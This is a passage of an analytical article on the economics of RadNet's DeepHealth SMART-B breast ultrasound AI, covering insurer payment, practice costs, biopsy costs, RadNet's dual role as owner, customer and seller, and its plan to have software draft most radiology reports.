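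DeepHealth states in a footnote to its July announcement that payment depends on the insurer's policy. RadNet has not published the share of its thyroid claims that insurers pay, which would be the best guide to how often they will pay for the breast software.

### The $40 charge for mammography

RadNet already earns money from AI that insurers do not cover. In its Enhanced Breast Cancer Detection program, women having a screening mammogram can pay $40 for an additional AI analysis. On the August call, RadNet reported that revenue from the program had risen 16% in a year.

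RadNet's statements about breast ultrasound mention billing insurers but not a similar charge to patients. Such a charge would be harder to justify for ultrasound, because SMART-B is meant to be part of how the radiologist reads and reports the exam, whereas a woman can decline the mammography analysis and still have an ordinary mammogram. Many ultrasound patients have also just found a lump and may not feel free to refuse an extra test.

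A practice's contract with an insurer may also prevent it from charging patients for a service the insurer has refused to cover. To charge a Medicare patient for a service it expects Medicare to reject as medically unnecessary, the practice generally needs the patient to sign a notice beforehand.

### The economics for a practice

DeepHealth has not published a price for the breast software. The only clue is an outside customer's contract for the thyroid software. RadNet valued that contract at close to $400,000 in total but did not give its length or the number of exams. The price would be about $6.70 an exam over three years at 20,000 exams a year, or $1.60 over five years at 50,000 exams a year.

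The table estimates the other amounts for 1,000 diagnostic exams with one lesion each, assuming 10% of the lesions are cancerous. It uses Tynbil's $66 payment, the seconds saved in the BU-CAD and thyroid studies, and the changes in flagged lesions from See-Mode's reader study. It also assumes that a radiologist costs $250 an hour, a sonographer costs $50 an hour, and a biopsy with laboratory analysis costs $1,500. A practice should replace these three assumptions with its own figures.

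| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if insurers accept every claim | 1,000 × $66 | $66,000 |
| Payment if they accept one claim in four | 250 × $66 | $16,500 |
| Radiologist time saved | 3.3 to 7.7 hours × $250 | $800 to $1,900 |
| Sonographer time saved, if each exam is 10 minutes shorter | 167 hours × $50 | $8,300 |
| Additional biopsies, for 8 cancers and 40 benign lesions | 48 × $1,500 | $72,000 |

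The radiologist time saved is worth only $1 or $2 an exam in this example. Even if the advertised 37% saving applied to a full four-minute reading, it would be worth about $6. Whether insurers pay matters much more. If they pay nothing, the practice saves at most about $10 an exam on staff time, and most of that depends on a reduction in scanning time that no one has yet shown for breast exams.

That expected reduction is based on RadNet's experience with thyroid scans. In May, Wesdorp told investors that RadNet had cut thyroid appointments from 30 minutes to 20 at nearly 300 sites, which lets a sonographer see three patients an hour instead of two. In August, Sokka predicted that breast scans would also become a third shorter. The extra appointments could be worth more to RadNet than the saved staff time, because it can't meet the demand for ultrasound at many of its machines.

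The thyroid software seems to have had a modest effect on total ultrasound volume so far. Mark Stolper, RadNet's chief financial officer, said in May that ultrasound volume at existing centres had grown by about 2.1%, and linked some of the growth to the software. Thyroid exams make up about 9% of RadNet's ultrasounds, so filling every freed appointment would have added only about 4%. Breast exams are about four times as common, so the same cut in appointment length would free far more time.

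### The cost to insurers and patients

The largest amount in the table is for biopsies, which the practice does not pay for. If an insurer accepted every claim, it and its patients would together spend about $138,000 more per 1,000 exams for 8 additional flagged cancers, or about $17,000 each. If only 2 of the 8 result from better grading and the others from better-placed boxes, the cost is about $65,000 for each of the 2. These figures leave out any savings from earlier treatment, and radiologists would have found some of the cancers at a follow-up scan anyway.

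Patients who haven't met their annual insurance deductible may have to pay for part or all of a biopsy, while a practice that performs its own biopsies earns money from the additional ones. This is another reason to monitor how many of the additional biopsies find cancer.

### RadNet as owner, customer and seller

RadNet could gain from the software by selling it to other providers, using it to see more patients, and billing insurers for it. If insurers accepted 700,000 claims a year at $66 an exam, RadNet would receive about $46 million, roughly 2% of the revenue it expects from its imaging centres in 2026. If they accepted only one in four of those claims, it would receive under $12 million.

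RadNet has not given investors its own estimate. When an analyst asked on the August call what the clearance would mean in numbers, Sokka gave the exam volume and described the expected benefits but gave no dollar amount.

According to Byerly, RadNet expects its Digital Health division as a whole to bring in revenue of $135 million to $145 million in 2026, and to have annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, of more than $140 million by the end of that year. Recurring revenue was $112.6 million at the end of September.

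RadNet is a large customer of the division, supplying about 35% of its revenue in the third quarter. Outside customers supplied $21.4 million of the $32.9 million total. DeepHealth (2026) reported a similar split in recurring revenue for June. Payments from RadNet's centres to DeepHealth can increase the division's revenue, but not the revenue of RadNet as a whole. Installing SMART-B at hundreds of RadNet centres would show that the software can run at a large scale, but not that independent buyers chose it over competitors.

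In *RadNet: The AI Story That Doesn't Add Up*, Hunterbrook is sceptical of the division's growth and describes the division as largely a collection of acquired businesses. An investment fund affiliated with Hunterbrook can profit from its reporting, so its account also needs checking. RadNet's own figures support part of the criticism. Digital Health revenue grew by about $11.7 million between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and recent acquisitions contributed about $9.3 million of the revenue in the 2026 quarter.

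An independent practice near a RadNet centre would also be buying from a competitor. Its contract should specify what DeepHealth can do with its images and exam volumes, and whether RadNet's imaging business can see them.

### The plan to draft most reports automatically

SMART-B is part of a larger plan to have software draft the reports for most of RadNet's exams. RadNet's executives use several percentages for this plan, and they measure different things:

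- **Clinical AI:** In its first-quarter results, RadNet (2026) estimated that more than 70% of its studies could go through AI image analysis by the end of 2026. Some of this software only marks findings and does not write a report.
- **Reporting Pro:** This is DeepHealth's program for producing reports. Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026) lists its functions as speech recognition, AI findings, measurements, AI-written impressions and quality checks. In November, Sokka said that it covered more than 30% of RadNet's exams and would cover all of them by the end of March 2027. It will replace PowerScribe, the dictation program RadNet uses now.
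- **Automatic drafts:** In August, Wesdorp expected software to draft close to 15% of reports by the end of 2026 and more than 50% by the end of June 2027. By November, the target for 50% was "by the third quarter of 2027", which may be a short delay or only a looser way of giving the same date.

Breast ultrasound would be the largest ultrasound application in this plan. Together with the thyroid software, it would cover about 40% of RadNet's more than 3 million ultrasounds a year. Many of the remaining draft reports would have to be for X-rays, because RadNet's mammography AI does not yet draft reports. Wesdorp expects automatic drafts to improve reporting productivity by 20% to 30%, and RadNet's chief executive, Howard Berger, presents them as a way to address the shortage of radiologists.

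RadNet's model is again its thyroid software. Wesdorp said that radiologists sign more than 90% of that software's draft reports without changes, and that RadNet plans to "drive the same results" with breast ultrasound. This goal would be worrying for breast lesions, because SMART-B alone would flag about 53% of them at a prevalence of 10%. If radiologists changed no more than 10% of the drafts, they would recommend biopsy for at least 43% of lesions. A 90% acceptance rate could be safer if many of the drafts were for normal exams or simple cysts, so RadNet should report the rate separately for exams in which the software grades a lesion 3 or higher.
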